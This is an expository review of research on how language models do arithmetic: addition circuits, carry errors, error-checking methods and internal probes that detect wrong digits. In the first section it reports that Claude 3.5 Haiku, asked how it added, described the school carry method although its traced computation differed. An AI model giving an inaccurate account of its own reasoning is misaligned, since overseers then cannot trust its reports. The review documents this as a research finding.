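### Two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, appears to work out a sum's rough size and its exact last digit separately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it computes "36+59=". They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that was built from features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then mapped how these features influenced one another and checked some of the links by changing features in the original model.

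One path through the network is approximate. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and from there to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path is exact about the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method with a carried 1.)

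The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside written sums. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

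A model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", Haiku correctly writes 27. The features for 4+5 push the model towards writing "9", but other features, which respond to the form of the expression, lead it to use the 9 in the multiplication instead.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose to present successes. The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly. Their experiments are good evidence that these two paths exist in Haiku, but they can't establish how often the model relies on them or what happens when it gets a sum wrong.

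### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies part of an addition mechanism in individual neurons. The study began with calendar questions. When asked "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The model arranges the months in a circle, but it doesn't appear to find the answer by moving halfway round it.

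Patching shows this in both directions. When the researchers inserted the relevant part of the model's activity on "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, it tended to write 14, but sometimes wrote 114. This is the mistake to expect from circles with periods of up to 100, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on all of them.

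The addition takes place largely in the MLP at layer 18. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, Feucht and colleagues could change either operand separately just before this MLP, with more than 95% success. Just after it, they could change the result but no longer the individual operands. For plain sums, the shift from operands to result is less clear-cut, and the model may start combining the operands earlier.

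Addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Silencing them cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%, with most of the drop on sums of two large numbers, so some of those neurons probably help the model account for the size of the numbers.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Each neuron's output acts like an arrow on the plane of its group's circle, and the group's arrows add up to one that points at the sum. Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, describes this in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, as several small additions done in parallel, one for each circle. Two of the neurons handle whether a number is odd or even. Silencing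 only those two made the model give less probability to the correct answer and more to the neighbouring numbers.

This module offers a clue to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Unlike GPT-J's neurons, each of Llama's neurons takes two readings from the residual stream and multiplies them, which is the operation the trigonometric identity needs. In the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from each operand, but in plain addition all 28 mix the operands in both readings. The neurons' structure therefore fits the identity, but does not show that Llama uses it for 36+59.

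Feucht and colleagues also moved the points on the circles to match a different sum, and the model's answer changed accordingly, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire acknowledges this and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The experiment shows that later layers respond to the circles, but at natural size other information may influence the answer just as much. The silencing experiments don't have this weakness.

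The calendar questions also show that a model can add correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama often fails on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers transferred its activity from failed questions about months into a plain sum, the model wrote the correct total (30 for the October question) in 63% of cases. In those cases, a monitor that checked only the sum at layer 18 would have missed the error.

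### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that a model does arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than by following one general procedure. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with operands and answers that each fit in one token.

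One example is 226−68, which is 158. A neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular remainder, an operand within some range, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. No single rule is enough to identify 158, but each rule that applies raises its logit a little, and together they put it ahead of every other number.

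Nikankin and colleagues first located the circuit of attention heads and MLP layers and measured its faithfulness. They replaced all activity outside the circuit with averages and compared the correct answer's logit with the highest logit. The circuit scored 0.96 across the four operations, on a scale where 0 means all activity is replaced with averages and 1 is the full model. The score is based on logits, so it doesn't mean the circuit gets 96% of problems right.

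Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers classified 91% of these neurons as following at least one rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covers met a threshold of 0.6. The researchers identified the rules by looking at the neurons' activity, so the 91% partly reflects what people find easy to recognise.

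Silencing neurons gives stronger evidence. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. It fell much further when they silenced neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem.

They then compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which suggests that the errors didn't come from gaps in the collection. But together, the neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on those problems. Some neurons fail to respond to a problem their rule should cover, and others respond but raise the correct answer's logit too little.

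These findings suggest that errors would be hard to detect from the active rules. Counting the rules would not pick out the wrong answers, and the difference in support was small. Measuring that support also requires the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't have.

Models seem to use the same neurons to solve problems in different forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each form, and the lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

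Sometimes a model solved a problem in one form and failed it in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit. But both runs had the same operands, and the model had largely computed the answer by the point in the successful run where the activity was copied, so the copied activity may have supplied the answer. The experiment also doesn't explain why the activity was wrong in the failed run.

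*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports similar results from a different method, used on five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were alike, and had little in common with the circuits for grammar.

### A circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers worked with three-digit additions and subtractions that needed no carry. In one example, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347+231, which is 578, and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261+512, which is 773. If the groups are independent, only the last digit should change, giving 573.

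In Llama 3 8B, replacing one group produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In both models, the intended answer gained more probability than any other altered answer. These models therefore handle the digits partly separately, even though they write the whole number as one token. Most replacements in the larger model failed to change the answer, so other neurons or components must also contribute.

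A further experiment tested whether the units neurons also produce the carry. The researchers gave the model 347+231 but replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12. The last digit of the answer should then become 2, and if these neurons also produce the carry, the tens digit should go up by one, giving 582 instead of 572. Across 200 such pairs of sums, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, so the carry must come largely from outside the units neurons.

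This result also tests the idea that the model combines a rough size with an exact last digit. If the model still had a size estimate of about 578 and a new last digit of 2, the closest match would be 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. The experiment therefore favours the idea that the model stores the tens digit separately. It isn't decisive, because the average includes pairs for which leaving out the carry also gives the closest match.

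Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, *Modular Arithmetic* finds a large group of neurons for that digit and a short-lived group for the tens, in layers 28 to 31, but none for the units. The model seems to compute the digit it needs now and enough of the next one to determine the carry.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Readout* that a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, has already computed the second digit of an answer when it writes the first. They turned off its thinking mode and gave it additions and subtractions with answers up to 99, as text and as images. At layer 43 of 48, just before the first digit, they identified 22 directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. Swapping activity along these directions between two problems replaced the whole answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on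 the operation and the type of input.

The output layer uses nine of those directions to choose between the ten digits. Juan and colleagues then swapped only the other 13, using pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but in 77.6% of cases its next digit came from the other answer. They found the same pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

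A monitor might therefore be able to read a digit one pass before the model writes it. The experiment can't show whether the model also prepares digits further ahead, because the answers had at most two digits.

### How far the accounts agree

Several of these accounts could describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder rule, and Feucht and colleagues would put it in the group with period 5. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests it is part of the units circuit, since the remainder depends only on the last digit. A small check in Llama 3 8B supports this, since a neuron for odd and even results turned up in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 turned up in the hundreds circuit.

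The circuits differ greatly in size, mostly because the researchers chose neurons in different ways. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons that write to the directions carrying the sum, and found 28 in one layer. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer and kept 200 per layer. *Modular Arithmetic* used a much looser condition, selecting neurons whose activity varies with the digits in one column. In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60% of the neurons in each layer met this condition.

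The accounts conflict over whether the neurons together carry out a general method. If a model rotates circles, the same procedure works for every pair of numbers, and errors come from imprecise angles. If it uses a bag of heuristics, it can fail on one problem because a particular neuron didn't respond, yet succeed on a very similar one. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves for addition, but consider them only part of a larger mixture.

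How a model computes an answer probably depends on the model. Juan and colleagues selected the half of their directions that best matched waves and tested how much of the effect on the answer these could reproduce. In Llama 3.1 8B they reproduced 84% of it, which leaves little for other mechanisms at that point in the network, but in Gemma 4 12B they reproduced only 23%. Part of the difference may come from the tokeniser, since a model about to write a single digit needs directions that separate the ten digits. Even so, a detector that checked only for circles would miss most of what determines Gemma's answer.

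Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of separate paths for approximate size and the exact last digit is consistent with either rotation or table lookup. The last-digit path plays the same role as the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and the size path plays the same role as the circle that repeats every 100 or the number line. But the features behave like entries in a table, and Lindsey and colleagues explained them without using rotation.

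### Subtraction, multiplication and division

Subtraction shares more with addition in how the answer is represented than in which neurons compute it. In Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* found that only 9% to 20% of the 100 neurons most sensitive to each digit were the same for both operations. Yet in Gemma 4 12B, Juan and colleagues found that the directions that carry the answer to an addition kept about 77% of their effect when used on a subtraction. The findings come from different models, but they are compatible, because different neurons can write their results to the same directions.

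Multiplication is harder to do with circles, because adding 59 turns every number through the same angle, while multiplying by 59 turns each number through a different one. The last digit is still easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Both 6×9 and 36×59 end in 4, so a memorised table would be enough. The other digits require a much more precise estimate of the answer's size. Once the last digit is known, an estimate within about 5% is enough to find the tens digit of 36+59, but for 36×59, which is 2,124, it has to be within about 0.24%. A rough estimate and an exact last digit would not determine the digits in between.

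Whole-number division often requires less precision. 226 divided by 68 is about 3.32, so any estimate that is at least 3 and less than 4 rounds down to the correct answer, 3. Consistent with this, Nikankin and colleagues found a type of neuron that raises the logits of a small set of possible quotients.

Their account covers multiplication and division as well as addition, and they found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. For all four operations, Naganna and colleagues found neurons shared between problems written in symbols, in words and in code. They advise caution about division because the answers they could test were much less varied. Both studies identify neurons that matter for multiplication, but neither explains step by step how a model computes the middle digits of a product, as adding angles does for a sum.

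## How calculations go wrong

Suppose a shop orders 36 boxes at £59 each and a language model works out the bill, which should be £2,124. If the model multiplies 36 by 59 and gets 2,144, it has made a calculation error, because it used the right numbers and operation but got the wrong result. If it uses last year's price of £49 and gets £1,764, it has made a set-up error, because it multiplied correctly but used a wrong number. Using the wrong unit, formula or source is also a set-up error.

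A model makes a copying error if it gets 2,124 and then writes 2,214 in its summary. It can also miscopy a number from the question, which makes the answer wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Reporting the result as "about £2,100" is a rounding choice, which is acceptable in a rough budget but not on an invoice.

How often each kind of error occurs depends on the task and on how strictly graders treat rounding. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested models including Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, attributes 33.4% of wrong answers to calculation errors and 34.7% to rounding or precision errors. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors Llama 3.1 8B made in medical calculations when it wrote out its steps. Of 2,460 errors, 426 were arithmetic errors and 11 were rounding errors. Nearly all the rest were set-up errors, such as using the wrong formula or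 treating 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL.

These counts are approximate because language models did much of the sorting. In the medical study, the model that sorted the errors agreed with experts about arithmetic errors 73.9% of the time. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used a model to find copying slips and arithmetic errors in probability problems. The first author checked 30 labels of each type and agreed with 25 of the copying labels and 23 of the arithmetic labels.

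Bare sums avoid this difficulty. The prompt supplies the numbers and the operation, so a program can identify every wrong answer. The pattern of wrong digits also gives clues about the cause.

### Carry potential and noise

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that most errors in long additions come from rounding an imprecise estimate. In school addition, each column passes a whole number to the next. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model instead estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down to get the carry. The carry potential of a column is the value that all the columns to its right push into it:

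$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the total in the column after that, and so on. In 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential entering the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1, and the hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is 1+3+1+1 = 6.

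According to this account, which Wen and colleagues call the noisy quantisation model, the network does not have the exact potential. It has $\Phi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The model gets the carry wrong if this error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of that is

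$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the whole number beneath $\Phi$, so that the model loses a carry. The second is the chance that it reaches the next whole number, so that the model adds a false one. The first term makes no sense when the potential is below 1, because a carry can't be negative.

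Wen and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads and writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers, told it to write only the answer, and stopped it at its first wrong digit, so no digit they analysed came after an error. They compared the rate of off-by-one errors at each level of carry potential with the formula's prediction.

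The formula fit best with a noise level $\sigma$ of about 0.05, giving an R² of 0.80, which is good for a formula with one adjustable number. Errors were most common when the potential was near 1 or 2 and rarest when it was about halfway between whole numbers. The formula covers only off-by-one errors, but these are the great majority. At the fifth digit of the answer, they made up 657 of 705 errors.

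"Noise" here means that the model's imprecision varies from one sum to another. Repeating a question would not average it out, because Qwen3-4B always picked the highest-scoring token and so would normally give the same wrong answer.

The same pattern appeared in two other models, with a somewhat weaker fit (R² of about 0.7). The noise level was about 0.05 in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and 0.07 in Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers. Adding more numbers at once raised the noise level from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At a noise level of 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of about 4.5% even when the potential is exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

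The first and last columns do not follow the curve. The units column has no column to its right, so the model has no incoming carry to get wrong.

Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's final-layer activity along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, and measured how large a push it took to change the written digit. In one sum with a potential of 1.96, the model had written 5 instead of 4, and a push of 0.1 corrected the error. Correct digits with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36 changed only after pushes of about 0.5. These results match the theory's prediction, but they come from a handful of representative cases.

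### Two sums worked through the formula

The potential in 123+392+136 is 1.51, so the estimate would have to fall by more than 0.51 or rise by at least 0.49 to change the carry. With a noise level of 0.05, the smaller of these shifts is 9.8 standard deviations, and the chance of such an error is far below one in a billion.

In 145+254, the tens digits add up to 9 and so do the units digits, so the potential entering the hundreds column is 0.99. The correct carry is 0, but an error of 0.01, or 0.2 standard deviations, would push the estimate up to 1. Since $Q(0.2)$ is 0.42, the formula gives a 42% chance of a false carry, which would turn 399 into 499.

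That figure only illustrates the formula. The noise level comes from sums of three 10-digit numbers, and nobody has shown that it applies to a sum of two short ones.

### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) offers a different explanation for errors at the same places. It proposes that a model about to write a digit uses only the next column to predict whether there will be a carry. In a sum of two numbers, that column is enough unless its digits add up to 9, in which case the model has to guess.

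In 147+255, the units digits add up to 12, so 1 is carried to the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, and the carry makes 10, so 1 is also carried to the hundreds. The correct answer is 402. A model that predicts no carry into the hundreds will write 302 if it gets the other digits right.

Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both generate numbers one digit at a time. They measured how often the models got the hundreds digit right in five sets of 100 three-digit sums.

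| Total of the tens digits | Carry from the units? | Carry into the hundreds? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | No | 100% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Yes | No | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | No | No | 71% | 86% |

The results show where these models fail, but they don't fit the proposed rule exactly. A model that guessed whenever the total was 9 would be right in half of those cases. These models were right in 71% to 86% of them, so they must get some information from the units column.

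The overall scores support the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their rule would get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% that the models achieved. But they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. A total of 9 is the most common, occurring in 10% of random digit pairs, so the rule would be right about 95% of the time, which is lower than three of the four scores.

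The noise formula allows for partial information. With random units digits and a noise level of 0.05, it gives average error rates of about 32% for the fourth row of the table and 24% for the fifth, compared with observed rates of 19–23% and 14–29%. The predictions are in roughly the right range, although the noise level comes from a different model and longer sums. The formula also predicts fewer errors as the units total gets further from the point where a carry begins. A coin flip would show no such trend, so sorting these errors by units total would help distinguish the two explanations.

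Adding more numbers makes it harder to predict a carry from one column. With four numbers, a column total of 28 may produce a carry of 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues' rule predicts 87.8% accuracy on the first digit of such sums. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma-7B got that digit right 90.7% of the time and Mistral-7B 81.4%. Gemma-7B got the whole answer right only 54.5% of the time, and Mistral-7B only 43.7%.

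Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three digits as one token, made no errors on the hard three-digit sums. It did make errors on six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In 111,382+111,634, the carry starts in the tens column, passes through a hundreds column whose digits add up to 9, and changes the last digit of the first token. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such sums. Larger tokens therefore move the problem to the boundary between tokens without removing it. Baeumel and colleagues did not test subtraction or larger models in the same families.

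### The same errors in larger models

In 2025, Bie and colleagues tested commercial models on sums of up to 100 digits and found similar errors. They define a close carry as a column whose total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10. Such a column passes on a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. A model makes a close-carry error when it carries from a total of 9 or fails to carry from a total of 10. About 20% of columns in random sums are close carries.

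The other common error is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. For example, 555,555+123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. The two types made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers.

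Close-carry errors seem to occur largely independently of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with independent probability $p$, it gets all $n$ close carries in a sum right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% risk at each one, a 100-digit sum with 20 close carries would be correct about 82% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall steadily as sums get longer, even if the model is no worse at any single column. Bie and colleagues tested the independence assumption on sums with exactly 15 close carries. It fit Gemma 3 27B best, while several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the assumption predicts.

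The number of carries doesn't reliably predict how hard a sum is for a model, even when the model writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints from different stages of a model's training. The checkpoints got 96.8–100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column. When the digits looked likely to produce a long chain of carries but didn't, accuracy was 65.6–73.8%, the lowest of any type of sum in the comparison.

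### Multiplication errors follow a different pattern

Multiplication includes a series of additions, so carry noise might explain its errors too. Bolton and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on five small open models, using 16,991 products that ranged from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. They fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two two-digit numbers. The best fit, at a noise level of 0.13, had an R² of −1.74, which means that a flat line at the average error rate would have fitted better.

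One likely reason is that carries in multiplication are much larger. The carry potential in a sum of three numbers never reaches 3, but the potential entering the hundreds column in 99×99 is 17.01, because the two partial products in the tens column add up to 162 and the units product is 81. The model also has to calculate the partial products before adding them, and it may get any of them wrong. Carries still matter, since accuracy generally fell as products needed more of them.

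Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually close, with a mean relative error of 1.1%. In 92.7% of the 3,542 answers with a wrong tens digit, that digit and the correct one were both odd or both even. Random wrong digits would match in this way 44.4% of the time. For 36×59, which is 2,124, the model would be far more likely to write 2,104 or 2,144 than 2,114 or 2,134.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
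|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma showed no such effect. The tokeniser doesn't fully explain this, because Gemma's also splits numbers into single digits, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama made no difference. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to appear. But Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity.

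Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. They did not look inside the model, so this remains a hypothesis. It is plausible because the parity of a product's tens digit is easier to find than the digit. That parity depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied and on whether their tens digits are odd or even.

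The errors are also concentrated in the middle of the answer. Among products of numbers with one or two digits, Qwen3.5-2B gave about 3,000 wrong answers, and 2,920 of them had the wrong tens digit. A model that combines a rough size with an exact last digit would likely make this kind of error. However, 64% of errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which looks more like a carry problem, although only the largest products have those columns.

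### Why near misses look plausible

Someone checking a number without redoing the calculation usually checks that it is about the right size, and perhaps that its last digit is right. These are also the two properties that models most often get right. When Qwen3.5-2B gets a product wrong, its answer is typically about 1% off, so it would pass both checks if the last digit were correct.

Carry errors in long sums are even harder to see. In an example from Wen and colleagues, three 12-digit numbers add up to 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first six digits and the last three are correct, and the answer is off by less than one part in ten million. The potential entering the column where the error began was 0.899, close enough to 1 for the formula to give about a 2% chance of a false carry.

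Tests of human arithmetic suggest that people are worse at rejecting a wrong answer when it is close to the true one and is odd or even as it should be. In *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, participants took 606 milliseconds to reject wrong answers close to the true one and 583 milliseconds to reject more distant ones, and they were more accurate on the distant ones. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* cites studies in which people rejected 6×4=23 faster than 6×4=22, because a product of two even numbers can't be odd. These effects are small and come from simple problems.

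Automated graders can miss the same errors if they allow a margin of error. MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems, originally accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one. When Wang and colleagues removed faulty problems, tightened the margin and checked each step, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some answers had been within 5% despite a wrong formula or input.

A model checking a figure may also do the arithmetic correctly and still accept a number that is close but wrong. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a model that was checking a citation against its source. It correctly subtracted 1,315 from 1,593 to get 278, then accepted the citation's figure of 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the model treated the error as rounding.

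### What quick arithmetic checks catch

One old way to check a whole-number answer without repeating the full calculation is to work out its last digit from the last digits of the operands. For example, 36×59 must end in 4 because 6×9 is 54.

The second method, casting out nines, compares remainders after division by 9. To find a number's remainder, add up its digits until one digit is left, counting 9 as 0. The remainder is 0 for 36 and 5 for 59, so 36 × 59 must have a remainder of 0 × 5 = 0. The digits of 2,124 add up to 9, which counts as 0, so it passes. The digits of 2,144 add up to 11 and then 2, so it fails.

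The two checks catch different errors. The table compares them with a size check that accepts anything within 5% of the correct answer.

| Error | Correct answer | Written answer | Size within 5% | Last digit | Remainder by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False carry in a long sum | 1,315,288,899,060 | 1,315,289,000,060 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong tens digit, right parity | 2,124 | 2,144 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
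| Wrong units digit | 2,124 | 2,126 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Misaligned operands | 679,011 | 5,679,006 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Copying slip that swaps two digits | 2,124 | 2,214 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Casting out nines works well against carry errors because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 9. If a single false or missed carry changes the answer by a power of ten, the remainder must change too. The check also catches any other single wrong digit, unless the model wrote 0 for 9 or 9 for 0. The last-digit check misses all errors further left.

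Casting out nines can't catch an error that consists only of misaligning the numbers, because shifting a number one place to the left multiplies it by 10, which doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9. But models often make further mistakes after misaligning the numbers, and those may change the remainder.

If wrong answers were random, about one in 90 would pass both the last-digit check and casting out nines. Model errors aren't random, so the actual share may be different. An answer that is off by exactly 90 or 900 always passes both checks.

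Neither check can detect a set-up error if it starts from the same wrong numbers. In the example of the boxes, 36 × 49 = 1,764 passes both checks because the multiplication is correct, even though the price is wrong. Rounding causes the opposite problem, because a total of "about £2,100" fails both checks even when the shop needs only an approximate figure.

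## Whether internal activity reveals an error before the answer appears

Casting out nines checks a finished answer against the numbers it came from. A monitor inside the network could flag an error earlier, during the forward pass that produces the wrong digit. Suppose a model adding 147 and 255 is about to start its answer with 3, although the correct sum is 402. One probe could read the digit the model will write, 3, another could read the correct digit, 4, and a third could predict only whether the model will be right.

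Results for these readings are easy to confuse because a good model's answer is usually correct. If a model gets 99% of sums right, a probe that reads only the model's coming answer will also match the true answer 99% of the time, without holding any information about errors. A true-answer probe should therefore be judged on the sums the model gets wrong. Accuracy is also misleading for an error detector, since one that never flagged an error would be right 99% of the time, so researchers usually test detectors on sets with about as many wrong answers as right ones, where guessing scores 50%.

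### Detecting a wrong first digit

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, built such detectors for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They gave it three-digit additions with sums below 1,000 and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign. Gemma writes one digit per token, so the next token is the hundreds digit, and the probes dealt only with that digit. It was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors the model made on almost 320,000 additions (about 1%), so this restriction leaves out very little.

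They picked 800 addition problems, balanced between right and wrong answers and across the digits the model wrote. They trained their probes on 70% of these and tested them on the rest. The simplest probe used one weighted sum to place the digit on a line. A circular probe used two weighted sums as the coordinates of a point and turned the point's angle into a digit. A logistic probe computed a separate weighted sum for each digit and picked the digit with the highest sum. The last, which they call the MLP probe, was a small network with 512 hidden units.

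The straight-line probe failed at every layer. The other three became more accurate with depth, and in the last few layers they identified the digit the model was about to write with roughly 92% accuracy. They were about as accurate when Sun and colleagues trained them on the true digit instead, although the model got half of the sums wrong.

Sun and colleagues tried five detectors for judging whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Three compared two separate probes, one for the model's digit and one for the true digit, and flagged an error when they disagreed. The fourth trained two circular probes jointly, and the fifth was an MLP trained directly on right and wrong answers. All were near chance in the early layers, but most passed 90% accuracy in the later ones, and the best reached 95.4%. Results were similar for a mixture of additions and subtractions, for sums of numbers up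 to 99,999, and for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different tokeniser.

The detectors also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took problems that need only addition from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, replaced the numbers with random ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation in a fixed format. Detectors trained only on bare sums were right about 85% of the time on these steps, almost as often as detectors trained on the steps themselves.

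The selection of examples may have helped the detectors. The right answers always came from the first equation of a solution, but the wrong ones could come from any equation. Later equations often add to a running total and so contain larger numbers, and a detector could use number size to pick out wrong answers without detecting the error itself.

The detectors' accuracy fell further when Gemma wrote its steps in ordinary language. The best detector was right 72% of the time on a set where guessing would be right half the time. Probes could still read the digit the model was about to write 87% of the time, but the correct digit only 69% of the time.

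### Whether the probe does the sum itself

A probe that reads 4 as the first digit of 147+255 may be adding the two operands itself. In that case a calculator would work better, since a program can take both numbers from the prompt and add them without error.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe was doing the addition itself by looking at layer 5, where MLP probes could read the individual digits of both operands with 88–100% accuracy. They argue that if a probe could add, the true-answer probe should already succeed at this layer. It became accurate only much deeper in the network, so it must depend on computation the model does after layer 5.

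The control excludes the simplest version of the objection, because a few hundred training sums were not enough for a small probe to learn addition from the digits as layer 5 stores them. But the probe could still be finishing a calculation that the model has partly done. If a later layer holds a column total and a rough carry, for example, the probe only has to combine them. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result than that they read a clean copy of the correct answer.

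*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can accurately read a value the model has not computed. On bare additions, ordinary probes could read both operands with 96–100% accuracy at the point where the answer begins, so the information needed to compute the sum is still there. Merin also gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems with single-digit numbers. Just before the model wrote the first result, probes could read the sum and difference of the two digits almost perfectly. They could also read four random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy. The model had no reason to compute those functions, so the probes must have worked them out from the digits.

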